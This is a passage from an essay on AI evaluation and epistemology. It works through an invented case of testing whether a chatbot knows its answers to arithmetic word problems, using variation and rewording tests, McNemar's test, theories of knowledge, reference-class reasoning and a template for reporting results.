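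The model that always adds two to both figures is a harder case. A reliabilist can accept its 27 as knowledge, but a virtue epistemologist has to decide whether the two additions form one strange competence or are two faults that cancel. If training strengthened them together because the combination gave right answers, "competence" seems the better word. If they arose separately and happen to cancel, they are more like the two gusts of wind. Examining the finished network might not show which happened, so the assessor could also need a record of its training, like the one Nanda and colleagues had.

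## Combining the results into a verdict: a worked assessment

Variation and adherence tests give an assessor several percentages, which can support different verdicts. The invented case below shows how to combine them.

A school wants to know whether a chatbot knows the answers it gives to arithmetic word problems. An assessor takes 200 two-step problems from a published workbook, including the bakery problem, and writes a variant of each by changing one number. A class of pupils finds the variants no harder than the originals. The chatbot answers every original and variant once, with written working and no calculator.

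The assessor writes down this plan and what will count as a pass beforehand. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends defining in advance what a test measures, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
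|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 136 | 52 | 188 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model got 94% of the originals right (95% interval about 90% to 97%) and 70% of the variants (about 63% to 76%). Of its 188 correct answers to originals, 136 (72%) passed the variation test. In 34 of the 52 failures, the model repeated its answer to the original.

### Is the drop more than chance?

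McNemar's test depends only on the 56 pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong. If changing the number made no difference, we would expect these pairs to split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. The actual split was 52 to 4, which gives

(52 − 4)² / (52 + 4) = 41.1

This is far above 3.84, so chance is a very poor explanation of the drop.

Some researchers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 39.4 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly. For a split at least as uneven as 52 to 4, that probability is about one in 90 billion. The choice of version matters more when few pairs are split. With a split of 5 to 0, the basic formula gives 5, which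 looks significant even though a fair coin would produce five heads or five tails about 6% of the time.

A small drop can produce a large figure. With 20,000 problems and a split of 520 to 400, the figure would be 15.7, although accuracy would have fallen by only 0.6 of a percentage point. The assessor should therefore also report the size of the drop, which in this assessment is 24 points, with an interval of about 17 to 31.

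### Adding the adherence test

The assessor next rewords each of the 188 problems in five ways that leave the answer unchanged. An answer passes if the model gets all five rewordings right, and 160 answers (85%) pass.

| | All rewordings right | Some rewording wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant right | 122 | 14 | 136 |
| Variant wrong | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Total | 160 | 28 | 188 |

122 answers, or 65% of the correct ones, passed both tests, with an interval of about 58% to 71%. The assessor has to count these answers directly. Multiplying the two pass rates, 72% and 85%, would imply only about 116, because answers that passed one test were more likely to pass the other.

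The 38 answers that passed only the adherence test would have seemed among the model's most dependable if the assessor had never changed a number.

### What each theory says

A simple reliabilist could describe the process as "answering problems from this workbook". That process is right 94% of the time, so if 90% is reliable enough, all 188 correct answers are justified, including those the model apparently recalled.

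The school, however, mainly cares about new problems. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates *benchmark accuracy* (how well a model does on a fixed set of questions) from *generalized accuracy* (how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions). The 94% is benchmark accuracy. The 70% on the variants is probably a better estimate for new problems, because the model can't have seen the variants before. If the process is "answering two-step word problems", it isn't reliable enough, and none of the 188 answers is justified, even those the model worked out carefully.

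A narrower description might do better. Suppose the assessor had checked before the test which problems were on a public homework website.

| Problems | Originals right | Variants right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 on the website | 79 | 38 | 37 |
| 120 not on the website | 109 | 102 | 99 |

On the problems that weren't on the website, the pairs split 10 to 3, which could be chance, and the model got about 88% right across both versions. On the problems from the website, the pairs split 42 to 1. A reliabilist who separates these processes would count the recalled answers as justified but not the calculated ones, because "answering a problem from the website as printed" is 99% reliable, while "answering an unfamiliar problem" just misses the 90% threshold. This result is awkward and the opposite of what the school wanted to find out, but it isn't absurd, since people are often surer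 of facts they have memorised than of sums they have just done.

On the tracking account, the number of answers that count as knowledge depends on how strictly we read the sensitivity condition. Nozick's wording requires only that the model give up its old answer when that answer becomes false. It did so in 154 cases, getting the variant right in 136 and giving a different wrong answer in 18. If the new answer must also be right, only the 136 pass, and adding the adherence condition reduces these to the 122. The 34 cases in which the model repeated its old answer fail on either reading, because it seems to have followed its memory when memory and calculation disagreed.

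Safety depends on how people will use the model. If pupils could easily change a number or bring a similar problem from another book, the model could easily have given a false answer by the same method, and the 122 answers are again the best candidates for safety. If pupils only ask about the workbook's own problems, perhaps in their own words, up to 160 answers could be safe. A robustness test could lower either figure.

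The verdict is least certain if knowledge requires competence. The 122 answers are what we would expect from a model that can do two-step arithmetic, but two faults that always cancel each other out would produce the same answers. Some of the other correct answers may come from competence at remembering, which is not the competence the school asked about.

Some definitions of knowledge also require more tests. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) includes one, drawn from the philosopher J.L. Austin, that requires a model to also be right about relevant claims that follow from what it knows. For the bakery problem, the assessor could ask whether the baker sold more than half his rolls. A model that answers 27 and then "no" would pass both of the other tests but fail to meet this definition.

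The most useful figure for the school is 122 out of 188, because the school wants answers that would change if the problem changed. A teacher who only wanted to check the workbook's printed answers could reasonably care more about the 94%.

### From the group to one answer

The pupil wants to know about her own answer, 27, and a percentage for 188 answers doesn't settle that. Philosophers call the step from a frequency in a group to the probability of a single case *direct inference*. According to *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, insurers, weather forecasters and doctors use it all the time.

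A single case belongs to many groups, and these can give different probabilities. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, quote an example in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Ten of those attending are boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is both a boy scout and a Canadian. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if we go by everyone attending, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians. He is the only Canadian boy scout there, so we have no record of others to consult.

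The pupil's answer is in the same position. In the variation test, 72% of the model's correct answers passed, but only 47% of its correct answers to problems on the website did, and the bakery problem was on the website. This is the generality problem again, applied to a prediction instead of a justification. Some theorists would refuse to give any figure for a single answer. Devanesan explains in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that, on Richard von Mises's theory of probability, a population of men with diabetes has a rate of heart attacks, but the probability for one particular man is undefined.

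Roth and Tolbert argue that the difficulty shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models often disagree about patients' risks, the outcomes for those patients as a group will show that at least one of the models is wrong. That could help a school that relies on thousands of answers, but it doesn't help a pupil who has only one.

If nobody has tested a question, the group's pass rate is a fair guide to how far to rely on the answer, as long as the question is the kind the assessor sampled and nothing known about it places it in a group with a clearly different rate. If the problem is on the website, for example, the assessor should use the 47% figure. Either rate describes only how often such answers pass, so this one may still fail.

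When someone has tested a particular question, the results for that question are much better evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) starts its version of the Blue Bus case with a witness who identifies the bus and is right about 70% of the time. Courts accept such a witness but are reluctant to rely on the company's share of the city's buses, even when that share is higher than 70%. One explanation is that the witness would probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company.

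A group pass rate is like the company's share, because it would be about the same however the model had reached 27. Changing 45 to 48 in the bakery problem is more like questioning the witness. If the model answers 24 to that variant and 27 to all five rewordings, the pupil's answer is one of the 122, and the assessor has evidence about this answer in particular. The assessor can strengthen that evidence by trying several more numbers.

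A single run is more informative when the model answers consistently. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question, so one correct answer about a table was better evidence that the model would get that question right again.

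### When results conflict

An assessor shouldn't average the results of different tests. The 38 answers that were right in every rewording but wrong when a number changed don't count as partly tracking the truth. If a theory requires both conditions, an answer that fails one isn't knowledge under that theory, however well it does on the other.

For each of the 14 answers that passed the variation test but failed the adherence test, the assessor should read the rewording that led to the failure before counting it against the model. If the rewording was ambiguous, the assessor should replace it and run the test again. If it was clear, the model can apparently do the sum but not reliably recognise it, and any claim about knowledge should cover only the wordings it answers correctly.

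Evidence that an answer was in the training data doesn't overturn a passing test result. An odd mechanism inside the network is a reason to run another test before changing the verdict.

The 18 wrong answers that didn't repeat the old answer are harder to classify. The model may have been unable to solve those variants, or it may have made slips that it would rarely repeat. The assessor could run each variant ten more times to find out, but would have to do the same for the variants the model got right, because rerunning only the failures would raise the score even if the model's ability hadn't changed.

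The assessor should withhold a verdict on an answer if there were too few runs to tell a slip from a settled error, if the question turned out to be faulty, or if it isn't the kind of question the plan covers. The assessor should also withhold one if two theories give different verdicts and the purpose of the assessment gives no reason to prefer either. The report should list these answers separately so that readers don't mistake an undecided case for a finding that the model doesn't know.

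### How reliable is reliable enough?

The 90% threshold was arbitrary, and many people would want a higher one for a hospital than for homework. Some philosophers think that whether someone knows a claim can itself depend partly on what would happen if they acted on it and were wrong. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) introduces this view. If it is right, the pupil might know that 27 rolls are left, while a baker who got the same answer from the same chatbot doesn't, because he is about to turn away a large order.

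On the traditional view, *purism*, only things related to truth, such as evidence and reliability, can make this difference. *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology* (Kim 2017) reports that many philosophers have abandoned purism in recent years. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* defends purism, and argues that stakes affect whether we go on inquiring but don't change the standard for knowledge. *Pragmatic Encroachment and the Threshold Problem* discusses Jessica Brown's argument that even if we accept that stakes matter, it is still hard to say where the threshold lies. It also raises the case of someone who faces several decisions to which the same claim matters.

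An assessor can leave this dispute open and calculate a threshold for action. Suppose checking an answer by hand has a cost C and always catches a mistake, and using a wrong answer costs L. If p is the chance that the answer is right, relying on it unchecked makes sense when

(1 − p) × L < C, or p > 1 − C/L.

If checking takes the pupil one minute and a wrong answer means ten minutes of corrections, p must be above 90% for her to skip the check. If a mistake would lose the baker 200 minutes, p must be above 99.5% for him. The AI's accuracy on new problems is about 70%, so both of them should check.

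A test of 200 questions is also far too small to show that the baker's threshold is met, since even 300 correct answers in a row are just about compatible with a 1% error rate.

When an agent works alone, nobody checks its answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. It also recommends that reports describe how severe errors are, since a system that rarely fails can still be unacceptable if its failures are disastrous.

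### Mistakes in reporting the result

The model answered 94% of the problems correctly, but it would be a mistake to say it "knows" all of those answers. At least 34 of them were probably recalled in a way that didn't depend on the numbers in the problems, and only 122 passed both tests.

The evidence supports blaming memorisation for only part of the 24-point drop. The 34 repeated answers suggest recall, but the 18 other failures show no particular sign of it.

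People also assume that a result for one version of a model holds for the next. The Princeton researchers compared 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily, but the models improved only slightly on an overall measure of consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures. A newer model can therefore be more accurate and still give less consistent answers.

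Published results often don't make clear which version of a model was tested. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results and found that sources could refer to the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a setting that controls how random the output is. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from just one organisation, so readers usually couldn't compare them with another organisation's results.

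### A template for the claim

A short statement can include what a reader needs to judge the claim:

> On [date], [model and exact version], with [tools and settings], answered [number] questions of [kind and source]. It got [number] right ([percentage and interval]). Of those answers, [number] changed correctly when the question changed, [number] stayed correct in [number] rewordings, and [number] did both. Under [theory], these results support the claim that [claim], but not the claim that [nearest stronger claim], because [failed or missing test].

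For the invented case, the assessor might write:

On 4 May, version 2.1 of the model answered 200 two-step problems from a published workbook, using written working but no calculator. It got 188 right (94%, interval 90–97%). Of those 188 answers, 136 changed correctly when one number in the problem changed, 160 stayed correct across five rewordings, and 122 did both (65%, interval 58–71%). On the tracking account, this supports the claim that the model knew those 122 answers, if it has beliefs at all. The result does not support the claim that the model is reliable on new problems, because the model got only 70% of the variants right.
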